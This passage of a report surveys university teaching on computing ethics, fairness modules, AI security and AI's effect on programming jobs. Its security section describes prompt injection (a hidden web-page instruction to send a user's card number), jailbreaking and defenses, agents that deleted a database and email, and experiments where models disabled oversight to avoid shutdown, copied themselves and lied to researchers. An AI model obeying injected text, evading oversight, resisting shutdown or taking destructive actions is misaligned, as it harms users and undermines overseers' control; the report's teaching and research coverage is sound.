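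The narrower teaching persists. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, studied 24 American syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses. At the predominantly white universities in the sample, classes on fairness dealt mostly with definitions, measures and ways to reduce bias, and few syllabi used the word "justice". The evidence is rough because a language model did much of the reading and at one point counted more syllabi than existed, though people then checked the counts. The model also detected some element of justice in 14 of the 24 courses, which suggests that more courses covered the topic than used the word.

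### What language models changed

Students can count COMPAS's false alarms because its predictions later turn out right or wrong. They can't do this with a chatbot's reference letters, which don't make predictions of that kind. But a class can give the chatbot the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, generate a hundred letters for each, and compare how often the letters describe the applicant as brilliant or helpful. The students have to choose which words to count, and a different list may give a different result.

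Judging whether generated images are biased requires choosing what to compare them with. If an image generator draws 80 men when asked for 100 surgeons, one student might call that biased because it isn't an even split. Another might answer that it matches the profession in some countries. As in the disagreement over COMPAS, each student is using a different definition of fairness, but here no formula connects the definitions.

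Unequal performance across languages is closer to the problem *Gender Shades* measured. Developers train most models on far more English than Swahili, so a model may answer the same medical question well in English and badly in Swahili. Students can test for this by translating a set of questions and scoring the answers in each language, as long as they check that the translation hasn't made the questions harder. It is unclear how many courses assign such an exercise.

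Researchers were already studying bias in language technology before 2022. A 2016 paper showed that a widely used program for representing words as numbers completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The paper is still on the reading list for *CS 281 Ethics of AI* (2025), in a section on fairness that consists mostly of formal papers from before ChatGPT.

Other recent courses add language models to the older material. University of Illinois Chicago's *CS 516* (2025) starts with the classic definitions of fairness and later turns to bias in large language models. Duke University's fall 2025 course covers both traditional risk scores and systems that generate text and images, and its themes include bias and alignment. The University of Chicago's *Ethics, Fairness, Responsibility, and Privacy in Data Science* (2020) focused on how data is handled and on the fairness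 of models trained on it. A related course there, *Engineering for Ethics, Privacy, and Fairness in Computer Systems* (2026), includes large language models among the technologies that raise ethical concerns.

Courses still teach COMPAS as a case ten years after "Machine Bias". The University of Pennsylvania's *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230* spent three class meetings on it in February 2026, after assigning first-week reading on responsible AI "in the generative era". In the same university's general machine learning course, *Lecture 25* (2025), the course's ethics lecture, uses COMPAS as its case study on fairness. The lecture's number suggests that bias still comes late in the term, as Garrett and colleagues found in most of the technical courses that covered ethics. Columbia University's *Ethical and Responsible AI* (2026) has students audit AI systems with ready-made fairness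 software, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did by hand.

These courses are too few to show how common the old cases remain, but instructors have a practical reason to keep them. Students get the same results from the Broward County file every term, while a company may update its chatbot after homework is assigned and before it's due.

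## How is ethics taught inside technical courses, and does it change students?

Any instructor can add a lesson on bias to a machine learning course, and some universities place ethics lessons throughout the computer science degree. After these lessons, students usually say they are more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it. There is much less evidence that they reason better or act differently at work. The published lessons mostly cover fairness, privacy and professional responsibility, and rarely cover alignment.

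### How the programs spread

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program grew out of two electives, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. By its second year, one of the electives had 140 students competing for 30 places. The founders decided to bring ethics into the regular courses. Grosz and colleagues report that the program began in spring 2017, when one philosophy PhD student wrote modules for four courses. Two PhD students added ten more courses the next academic year. In February 2019, The Harvard Crimson reported that the program had reached a dozen courses that semester.

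Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, helped other universities pay for similar work. It launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge in 2018 with Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* justified the prizes partly by noting that code now influences who gets parole, insurance or a housing loan. The first round gave $2.4 million to 17 projects, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. Some winners planned role-playing games, and others planned "red teams" to look for possible social harms in students' projects.

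By 2021 the funders had awarded $3.5 million, and in 2022 they extended the competition to Kenya and India, according to Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Mozilla (2023) announced another $2,225,000 for 15 American projects on topics such as biased data sets, AI ethics and accessible computing. The average award was about $141,000 in the first round and $148,000 in 2023. An award of that size might pay a postdoctoral philosopher for a year or two, but it wouldn't fund a permanent post.

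The University of Toronto built one of the largest programs. It began in 2020 as a two-year pilot, which reached 400 students in its first year, according to the university's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations*. By 2023–24, courses with ethics modules had more than 8,000 enrolments, according to the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* now lists over 10,000 a year, close to 2,000 of them outside computer science. These later figures count enrolments, so a student who takes three of these courses is counted three times.

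Universities have also organized and shared this teaching in other ways. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) cites Stanford as an example of adding modules across a whole computer science curriculum. MIT has published case studies on the ethics of computing since 2021, which instructors elsewhere can assign. At Brown University, teaching assistants who specialize in socially responsible computing worked with faculty to add ethical material to assignments, reaching 13 courses in a year (Cohen, Precel and colleagues, 2021). Bemidji State University in Minnesota hosts a free collection of modules, with expert evaluations of more than 40 of them.

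When these programs began, most technical courses had no ethics content. Dougherty cites a study by Saltz and colleagues that found it in only 12% of technical machine learning courses.

### One module from start to finish

Toronto's best-studied module taught beginners about contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. It ran in winter 2021 in a second programming course for computer science majors, according to *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a summary of the program's first evaluation. The students had one lesson in week 8 and another in week 12.

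Computer scientists and philosophers design Toronto's modules together and share the teaching. They chose contact tracing because it is both a programming problem and an ethical one. A tracing program has to record who met whom and search those records for people who may be infected. Recording more data helps it find more infections but also reveals more about everyone's movements and friends.

Students prepared before class to leave class time for discussion. The instructors then assigned each student a point of view to defend. A student playing a health professional might argue for storing exact locations for a month, while one playing someone who cares about privacy above all might accept only a list of anonymous codes that the phone deletes after two weeks. Assigned roles let students argue without revealing their own opinions, which made the discussion feel safer. The instructors aimed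 to teach students how to think about such a trade-off and let them reach their own conclusions.

The graded part was a short piece of writing worth 1% of the course grade. Grosz and colleagues advise counting the assignment toward the grade, even if only slightly, because students then understand that the material matters. For the same reason, they want the computer science professor to be in the room and to mention ethical issues at other points in the term.

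One of Harvard's early modules, for a course on designing interactive systems, was even closer to the students' own work. It asked whether developers must make their products usable by people with disabilities. The class discussed the difference between what morality requires and what is merely generous, as well as the philosopher John Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity. Students then worked in groups, playing developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website for disabled users, even if they had to do it in their own time. For the assignment, which was part of the final project, students had to say whether they would be obliged to make the product they had just designed accessible if they sold it.

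### What the modules cover

Grosz and colleagues list the module topics for all 14 courses in Harvard's 2017–18 pilot, and University of Toronto's *Modules* lists eight topics with the date on which someone last edited each one. Sorted by title, they look like this:

| Main topic | Harvard pilot, 2017–18 | Toronto, last edited before ChatGPT | Toronto, last edited after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
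| Fairness, including access for disabled people | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 6 |

Twelve of the 22 modules are mainly about fairness or privacy. The rest include modules on fake news and censorship, robots and work, addictive video games, and misleading charts. None has alignment, loss of control or catastrophic misuse in its title.

Some modules cover relevant material that their titles don't mention, though. Toronto's "Recommender System Objectives", last edited in April 2022, is a module for a machine learning course. Students learn how companies such as Netflix and Facebook choose what to show people, then discuss whether the algorithm should give users what they prefer or pursue another target, such as their well-being or more diverse content. This is an alignment question, even if the module never uses the word. Stanford's component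 on reinforcement learning covers much the same question about chatbots. Two titles from Harvard's pilot are also close to the topic: "Machines and Moral Decision-Making", for the introductory AI course, and "Verifiably Ethical Software Systems", for a course on programming languages.

Toronto's two pre-ChatGPT modules and all of Harvard's pilot predate the public's interest in chatbots. Of the later modules, only "Anthropomorphization in Natural Language Processing", about treating language programs as if they were human, has a title that suggests a change. But people treated ELIZA that way in the 1960s, and an edit in March 2024 doesn't mean the module was new.

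It is better to compare one course over time. The pilot module in Harvard's second programming course, CS 51, was called "Morally Responsible Software Engineering". Lattman attended the CS 51 module in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and describes it in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* The module still used older cases. The lecturer spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible", and the class then considered whether Facebook was responsible for letting advertisers discriminate by race in housing ads, and whether Amazon should have foreseen that its hiring algorithm would discriminate by sex.

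Public lists can also be incomplete. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes a Toronto module on deleting personal data that isn't among the eight listed. There may also be an unlisted module on safety, since Toronto names AI safety among the issues its students learn to grapple with.

Dougherty, who found no modules on the theory of computation in Harvard's repository, suggests one way to bring alignment into a theory course. Students in such courses usually learn Rice's theorem, which implies, for example, that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print the word "yes". The same holds for every property of what programs do, unless all programs have it or none do. Dougherty proposes following the proof with a short discussion in which students look for companies whose claims would require doing the impossible. The examples include automated content moderation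 and checks that an AI system behaves in an "aligned" way.

The idea would take little class time, since the theorem is already on the syllabus and Dougherty thinks fifteen minutes would be enough. An instructor would have to make clear that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Students who missed that distinction might conclude that checking AI systems is hopeless.

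### What students report afterwards

The first Toronto evaluation, by Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), compared students who had the contact tracing lessons with students in a different second programming course without ethics modules. At the start and end of the study, both groups answered six questions about their interest in the ethics of technology and their confidence in dealing with it. The highest possible score was 42.

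| | With modules | Without modules |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 217 | 624 |
| Average score before | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| Average score after | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Change | +4.25 | +0.34 |

On a seven-point scale, this is like the average answer moving from 4.7 to 5.4, a substantial gain for two lessons. The comparison group's score barely changed, so the gain is unlikely to come just from students being a few weeks further into their degree.

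However, the researchers did not assign students to the two courses at random. Women made up 24% of the group with modules and 38% of the group without them, and the first group also had fewer students whose parents hadn't gone to college. Other differences between the courses could have affected the result. Students who have just taken an ethics lesson may also guess what the researchers hope to hear.

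*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* compared 189 pairs of surveys taken before and after modules at Northeastern. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to search the results afterwards for favorable ones. They found that students' moral attitudes improved and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems in their careers. But the study had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than Toronto's that the modules caused the change. For other universities, the most useful finding may be that Northeastern ran the modules without a doctoral program in philosophy to supply teachers.

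The Toronto team then asked whether more modules produce a larger effect. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), students again benefited from a first module, but several modules in one semester did not raise their confidence further. Scores dropped between semesters, and a module in a later semester brought them back to their original level.

The founders of Harvard's program had predicted a "compounding effect" from repetition, but in Toronto later modules only restored a gain that had faded. University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* concludes that a modest number of modules spread over the degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes positive.

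*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index (2025)* looked at ethics teaching ranging from full courses to brief modules on professionalism. Students who had received any of it were more likely to value ethics training, but the link was weak (regression coefficient 0.11). The link with valuing the perspectives of marginalized people was even weaker and not statistically significant. Students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to choose courses that covered it, so the teaching may not explain even the first link.

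An increase in interest is good, but an increase in confidence is harder to judge, because a developer who wrongly believes they can recognize a dangerous design may do more harm than one who knows to ask for help. The questions were also about the ethics of technology in general, so a higher score does not show that a student learned anything about loss of control, or even about AI.

### Do they reason better or act differently?

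Dougherty cites a review that found 100 papers on teaching computing ethics in ACM's education venues through 2022. But Abdalla and colleagues note that only a few studies have observed students using what they learned in real situations. Most assess students' satisfaction, interest or awareness, which are much easier to measure.

One study they describe did look at reasoning. Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) gave hypothetical problems to students in a computing ethics course at a small university in the American Midwest. In these problems, they had to choose an app's default privacy settings, for example, or decide whether to meet a deadline by delivering software that might have bugs. The course had introduced several ethical theories, but few students mentioned or seemed to apply them. Students relied more on their own history, how serious the problem seemed, and what they assumed about the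 users.

That isn't necessarily a failure, since a student may have a good reason for choosing the strictest privacy setting without naming a philosopher. But the result raises doubts about modules that devote much of their hour to explaining a theory most students may never use.

In a third Toronto study, from 2024, researchers followed students into industrial and research placements. They asked whether the students had learned more about ethics on their own, recognized ethical issues at work, and found the modules helpful in dealing with them. The researchers concluded that modules can have such effects, but that the question needs more study. The Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes a data engineer who handled personal data more carefully because of the modules, and another student who added accessibility features that nobody had asked for. The program chose these examples, so they illustrate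 what it hopes to achieve but don't show how often it happens.

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about how they choose an employer. Nearly all came from universities that required some teaching of ethics. Respondents ranked six listed factors by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of five large technology companies.

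The survey then asked respondents about conflicts between their concerns and their job applications, such as worrying about military uses of their work but having applied to a company with military contracts. Only 55% of the respondents with such a conflict said the information made them less likely to apply. Some wrote that the job market left them no choice, and others that someone else would take the job anyway.

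The survey result is sobering, but it isn't strong evidence that ethics teaching fails. There was no comparison group, and students without ethics teaching might have ranked ethics even lower. Someone can also care about ethics and still put paying the rent first. The sample was small, and people who responded may differ from those who didn't.

The more useful finding for teachers may be that students underestimate each other's concern. Only 1% thought that people in their field would be strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but 22% were strongly concerned themselves. On military work, 30% were concerned and guessed that 17% of the field would be. An embedded module could correct this mistake fairly easily, because it asks students to talk together in class. Assigned roles like those in Toronto's contact tracing lesson would hide the mistake, unless students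 also had a chance to share their real views.

The survey also suggests that what ethics courses cover matters. Almost half of the respondents were not concerned about military use of their work, and an earlier study of ethics syllabi had found none that covered military applications. Some respondents approved of military work and called it patriotic, so the gap in teaching can't fully explain the lack of concern. Only one of the syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents presented students as having moral responsibilities in their future jobs.

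### Is one lecture enough, and who should give it?

Some of the bluntest criticism comes from students. Only around 50 of the nearly 200 students in CS 51 came to the ethics module that Lattman attended. The assignment was a 400-word essay on what to do about a foreseeably harmful design, and Lattman wrote that a decent engineer wouldn't choose that design. The lecture had not explained how to foresee the harm or what to do if a manager insisted on the design.

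Alison Simmons, the philosopher who co-founded the program, replied that the university couldn't offer a full set of team-taught courses and that modules were a way to reach many students. She expected repeated modules to have an effect, and said the real test would be graduates' work in industry. Toronto's results partly support her, since occasional modules seem to maintain students' interest, but they don't show that an hour is long enough to learn a hard subject. For example, it is difficult to explain in one class, let alone debate, whether people could correct a system more capable than themselves.

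A standalone course leaves more time for ethics than lessons embedded in technical courses. Mozilla reports the argument of Casey Fiesler, a technology ethics researcher, that an expert can teach such a course and students can study the underlying ideas instead of one application after another. But students may then treat ethics as separate from their technical work. Embedded lessons, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education*, lack a general framework for making decisions in new contexts. For example, a student may understand the trade-offs in contact tracing but not know where to start with face recognition. Departments with enough staff can avoid much of both problems by requiring a standalone course and also adding ethics modules to technical courses.

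The second objection is about who teaches the classes. *Technology Ethics in Action* reports that ethics classes in computer science are often taught by technical scholars who have studied some ethics on their own. Raji and her co-authors, who criticized courses for training engineers to see themselves as lone rescuers, want scholars from the humanities and social sciences to be full partners in the teaching. They say computer scientists tend to treat those fields as less important.

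Harvard and Toronto answer part of this criticism by bringing in philosophers, but Raji and her co-authors have other groups in mind too, and a philosopher may not be able to tell a class how police departments use software. Alexander Pedersen, a Harvard student, told Lattman that many of the philosophers also had a noticeable gap in their technical knowledge. He remembered a machine learning module that presented a philosophical concept and a flow chart when it could have explored biased data. Joint teaching, as in Toronto, is probably the best remedy, although each lesson then needs two teachers.

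Many departments would struggle to find even one professor willing to teach ethics. Georgia Tech reports that faculty resist teaching it because nobody taught it to them, because they think technical skills do more to help students find jobs, or because they worry about bringing politics into the classroom. A program that depends on volunteers will not reach courses taught by the most reluctant professors.

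Pedersen also called the program "almost just performative". A university can advertise thousands of enrolments while students skip the lecture and write what they think the grader wants. Naomi Bashkansky, a member of Harvard's student AI safety group, told Lattman that in these lectures "you kind of already know what the correct answer is going to be". She wanted the program to be ambitious enough to make students reconsider their careers. Others in the article disagreed, including Amy Zhou, who said the lectures had made her think about the world in different ways.

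How easily students can dismiss an ethics module depends a lot on the assignment. Salil Vadhan, who taught Harvard's CS 120, said that students there welcomed the break from technical material and that the module came with a homework problem on modeling definitions of fairness mathematically. Students can't solve that problem just by saying they intend to be ethical engineers.

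## How did teaching about security and jobs change once models could write code?

Before ChatGPT, some of the best-known computer security courses left AI out. Berkeley's introductory course, *CS 161* (Popa and Wagner, 2020), had two classes on Bitcoin and one on electronic voting, but none on AI. None of the 20 lectures in Stanford's equivalent, *CS155 Computer and Network Security* (2021), had AI in its title. Washington University in St. Louis' *Introduction to Computer Security* (2021) was an early exception, with a week on machine learning security and "adversarial AI".

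By spring 2026 Berkeley had three lectures on AI security and Stanford had one, and other universities offered whole courses on it. By then AI could also do much of the programming that computer science students were training to do. Computer ethics courses had discussed automation for decades, but usually as a threat to other people's jobs.

### How a cat becomes guacamole

Students who did learn about AI security before 2022 mostly learned about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier fail. Stanford University's *AI security* still shows the classic example, a photograph that a classifier labels as a tabby cat with 90% confidence. After an attacker adds noise too faint for people to notice, the classifier labels the photograph as guacamole with 100% confidence.

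The lecture states the attacker's problem as a formula:

find the *x*′ that maximizes ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖, subject to ‖*x* − *x*′‖ < *B*

Here *x* is the original photograph, *x*′ is the altered one, and *f* is the classifier. The double bars denote the size of a difference, and *B* limits how much the attacker may change the photograph. The defender wants any two inputs less than *B* apart to produce nearly the same output. The defender's task is much harder because the attacker needs only one altered photograph that works, while the defender has to rule out all of them.

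A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a photograph by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total of 2.2 means a 90% chance that the photograph shows a cat. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 0.007 typically moves the total by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel out. But if every change is chosen to lower the total, together they lower it by 150,000 × 0.007 × 0.01 = 10.5. The new total, −8.3, means the chance of a cat is about one in 4,000.

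Real neural networks are more complicated, and researchers disagree about why they fail this way. In *CY 7790*, an advanced course at Northeastern University, Oprea (2021) assigned a paper arguing that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see.

Attacks that fool classifiers suit a computer science class for some of the same reasons as bias, since students can measure the failure and test a remedy. The attacks also have obvious consequences. Berkeley's lectures show a road sign that researchers altered so that a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. But a student who learned only about these attacks would think AI security was only about preventing wrong labels.

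### When the data contains instructions

Alina Oprea taught another course on AI security at Northeastern four years later, and the two schedules show how much the subject had changed. The later course, *CY 4100*, spent a single class meeting on adversarial examples (Oprea, 2025).

| Topic | Class meetings in 2021 | Class meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 5 | 2 |
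| Privacy and model theft | 4 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | 0 | 3 |
| AI agents | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment of language models | 0 | 1 |
| Models that write code | 0 | 1 |

Some of the difference may come from the courses' aims, since these were separate courses. Still, most of the 2025 topics were hardly taught in 2021. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the older material as "classical (non-generative)" machine learning.

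Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. In *AI Security Lecture 1*, Popa (2026) explains to Berkeley students that a language model can't reliably distinguish commands from data because it receives both as text. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's credit card number to a stranger, the assistant may follow that instruction.

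A Stanford University lecture presents this mistake alongside older attacks that security students already know, in which a program treats data as commands. The lecture explains why some obvious remedies fail. If developers put markers around the untrusted text, the model may still follow instructions inside them. The same text may also fool a second model that checks for hidden instructions.

A better approach divides the work between two models. One collects the documents for a task without reading them, and the other reads them but has no access to anything else. The second model might still reveal confidential information in the documents, such as a performance review included in meeting notes. In a stronger defense, a model turns the user's request into a plan, and an ordinary program enforces rules on each step, such as never emailing anyone outside the company.

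Such limits matter most for AI agents, which can send email, run programs or spend money. The Stanford lecture describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in June 2025, that let an outsider steal confidential data just by sending an email. The lecture has also begun to cover damage that agents do without an attacker, and links to news stories about one agent that deleted a company's database and another that deleted a researcher's email.

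Other courses teach similar material. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) includes a standard industry list of weaknesses in AI applications, and Purdue University's *AI Agentic Security* covers how to limit which tools an agent may use and how to respond when something goes wrong. The seminar also covers "goal misgeneralization", the type of failure shown by the agent that ignored its coin.

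### Misalignment as a security threat

Berkeley's course goes furthest in connecting security with loss of control. *Intro to AI security* (2024) gave students a "very high level" introduction. Two years later, Popa divided the subject into attacks on AI, attacks by people using AI, and attacks by AI itself, also labeled misalignment in the slides.

The second category includes help with cyberattacks, fraud, and biological or nuclear weapons. In the third, Popa describes experiments in which models disabled oversight to avoid being shut down, tried to copy themselves to other servers, and lied when researchers asked what they had done. She warns that cheating to maximize reward may become more common as AI approaches human-level generality.

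This general security course teaches catastrophic risk, which CS2023 doesn't call for. However, attacks by AI fill only a few slides in three lectures, and the evidence comes from scenarios that researchers built to test the models. It shows what the models could do under those conditions but is little guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use. Students would need more than a few slides to discuss that difference.

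Stanford's lecture instead ends with what people can do with AI. It reports that Anthropic used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them severe. Flaws had become so easy to find that fixing them was now the bottleneck. The lecture also covers a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work without human intervention. Chaganti's fall 2026 seminar at Swarthmore College spends more time on defense. Students learn to use AI to detect intrusions and analyze malware, and they study its limits.

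What students are taught about AI's effects on security and jobs depends mostly on which course they take. In Stanford University's *CS155 Computer and Network Security* (2026), one of the 19 lectures is about AI, and it comes just before the final guest speaker.

### What models remember, and a course on privacy

Language models can also leak their training data, and larger models memorize more of it. Stanford University uses a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* as an example. If someone types the first half, a model may complete it word for word. The chance of this is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each word. If a model assigns each of 50 words a probability of 0.98, it reproduces the passage about 36% of the time. At 0.9 per word, the chance drops to about 0.5%. A model that has memorized a medical record can reveal it in the same way.

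Georgia Tech built a course around such problems. In *Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners*, Kenney and Antón (2025) describe how they proposed it in August 2023 and taught it the following spring. They first asked 11 Georgia Tech professors how their AI courses covered privacy. All 11 replied, but only one course had any real focus on privacy, in a single lecture. At other universities, Kenney and Antón found only two relevant courses, one at the University of Pennsylvania and one at Western University in Canada.

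Kenney and Antón's search missed some courses. Oprea's 2021 course had privacy in its title and spent four class meetings on it. Georgia Tech's course may still have been the first in the United States devoted to AI privacy engineering, as they believe, but the subject wasn't quite as neglected as their count suggests.

The course met twice a week for a term. Students learned to trace personal data through a system and assess the privacy risks. They then spent two classes on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so they reveal little about any one person. Later weeks covered generative AI, healthcare, lending and robotics.

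For the first project, students wrote two briefings to President Biden, one urging him to sign a proposed executive order on AI and one urging him not to. For the second, groups examined an open-source AI model for privacy harms and wrote a report. Most chose a large language model, although the schedule had only one week on generative AI. Students designed the third project themselves.

Anyone could enroll, and no assignment required programming. Kenney and Antón say the mix of students improved the discussions, but it must also have limited how much technical work the class could do together. In response to feedback, they decided to add more on bias, fairness and accountability. Loss of control isn't among the seven modules they propose for future teaching.

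### Code that works but isn't safe

AI coding tools made security an everyday problem for students. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), a study of how students use AI-generated code, cites research that found security flaws in about 40% of the code from one leading commercial model. Models are trained on public code, including code with old mistakes, and attackers can plant bad examples in the training data. In one experiment, developers whose assistant had been trained on such examples were more likely to introduce insecure code, and they overlooked the danger.

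The 40% figure varies with the model and the task, and it is probably out of date. The teaching problem remains because insecure code often does what it is supposed to do. A login page that accepts the right password can still let an attacker in, so a student who only checks that the program runs will miss the flaw. Popa adds that asking another AI to review the code isn't enough, because a comment in the code can contain an instruction to call it secure.

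*Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* describes four informal lectures that Khachaturov offered Cambridge students in early 2026 to supplement a first-year course. The lectures were optional and took place on Thursday evenings, so they probably attracted students who were already interested.

### Automation used to happen to other people

Wiener and Moor were thinking of factories when they wrote about automation. Employment wasn't among the main topics in Maner's starter kit, but by the 2000s the standard ethics textbooks had chapters on work.

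The students were rarely among the people at risk in these lessons. Harvard's robotics lesson, for example, was about restaurant staff. This made sense at the time because a computer science degree led to a well-paid job, and graduates were more likely to build such machines than to lose work to them.

Briefly's *The hottest Stanford computer science class isn't banning AI tools* quotes Brent Ju, a student who worried that "you might get replaced". Ju was taking a popular course whose lecturer, Mihail Eric, promised to teach students to code without writing a single line themselves.

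Enrolment has fallen too. In a fall 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of responding departments reported a drop in undergraduate computing enrolment. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrolment across the University of California dropped 6% that fall, after falling 3% the year before. Fear of AI may be one reason, but some students have moved to new degrees in AI, which would lower computer science enrolment even though those students are still studying computing.

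### Are young programmers losing work to AI?

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and sorted their occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

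Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower in 2026 than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had.

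The pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The sample also overrepresents large firms. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still in its "first inning".

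The 19% figure also covers many occupations besides programming, including customer service, and a gap remains when the researchers exclude computer jobs. The first version of the study, from August 2025, did report that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

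NUS-Google Workshops' *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from the National University of Singapore and Google, cites a 16% decline for young software developers, but that figure came from an earlier version of the ADP study and referred to young workers in all the exposed occupations.

Experiments on programmers' productivity have also had mixed results. The white paper cites one in which developers with an AI assistant finished a task about 55% faster, and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster. Both tested tools that are now old, so neither is a good guide to what a company can do with coding agents in late 2026.

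### Teaching students to check the machine

Departments have mostly responded by teaching students to use AI tools and check their output. At the University of Maryland, a fall 2026 course starts from the idea that when code becomes easy to produce, "every other phase of software development becomes the job". Students learn testing, code review, security and deployment, and practice deciding whether a piece of technical knowledge will still be useful in five years.

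Teachers are still working out what students need. *Syllabus and Policies*, for a spring 2026 Brown University course on building software with agents, says that it is unclear what kind of expertise is needed and that the teachers hope to learn about it along with the class.

The Singapore white paper has a plan for the whole degree. It draws on a November 2025 workshop with 30 academics and industry practitioners and a January 2026 workshop with 60 students and recent graduates. Both groups wanted students to memorize less syntax and work more on large, realistic projects. The graduate's job would be to supervise AI, which faculty described as a "junior engineer" that writes working code quickly but makes poor decisions about design and security.

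Programmers used to learn judgment and become senior by fixing small bugs and writing simple tests. If AI does those tasks, graduates need that judgment from the start. The participants called this the "Junior Engineer problem".

The tools can also interfere with learning. The white paper describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their practice work by 48%. On a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. How a course uses AI may therefore determine whether its students can check AI's work.

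The plan also assumes that checking will remain a human job. Participants wanted students to learn everything from ordinary code review to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. These are valuable skills, but a model that can find thousands of security flaws can do some of the checking too. Google, a co-organizer, sells AI coding tools and would benefit if every programmer used them. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but departments should be cautious about rebuilding a four-year degree around a division of labor that may change before the first students graduate.

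### Does this count as teaching about risk?

Learning to check AI-written code also teaches students something about AI risk. A student who finds a security hole in a generated program learns that AI can produce convincing but dangerous work, and prevents some harm. The same habit of checking code would have helped the makers of the Therac-25.

These courses teach much less about jobs. They help students compete in a labor market that AI is changing, but they seldom ask how the change affects everyone else. For example, a company that stops hiring beginners saves money and can still hope to recruit experienced programmers from its rivals, but if every company does this, nobody trains the next generation. Better coding skills may help a graduate get one of the remaining jobs, but they don't solve that problem.

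A few courses come closer to discussing jobs. In a 2025 course on AI developer tools, according to its *Syllabus*, students build software with and without AI and analyze its effect on the productivity of individuals, teams and organizations. That could easily lead to a discussion of how many people an organization still needs, though the course description doesn't mention one.

*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, a course at the University of Texas at Austin, spends the twelfth of its 14 weeks on "Workplace Impacts, Economics, and Policy". The course is open to students in every field and requires no programming, so it can reach future managers and lawyers as well as programmers. But that week has no assignment, and students can choose another topic for their final ethics project. The course's creators also mention a Stanford class, "The Social and Economic Impact of Artificial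 Intelligence", which also has no technical prerequisites.

Computer science students could also study job displacement as a design problem. The Singapore participants mentioned only in passing that engineers have an ethical responsibility to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them. A class could design two systems for a call center, one that answers customers by itself and one that suggests answers to the staff, then work out who would gain and lose from each.

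Instructors now have data for such a lesson. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors promise monthly updates of their main results on a public dashboard. Students could calculate the 19% gap themselves and then debate how much of it AI caused.

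## How did alignment and catastrophic risk become university courses?

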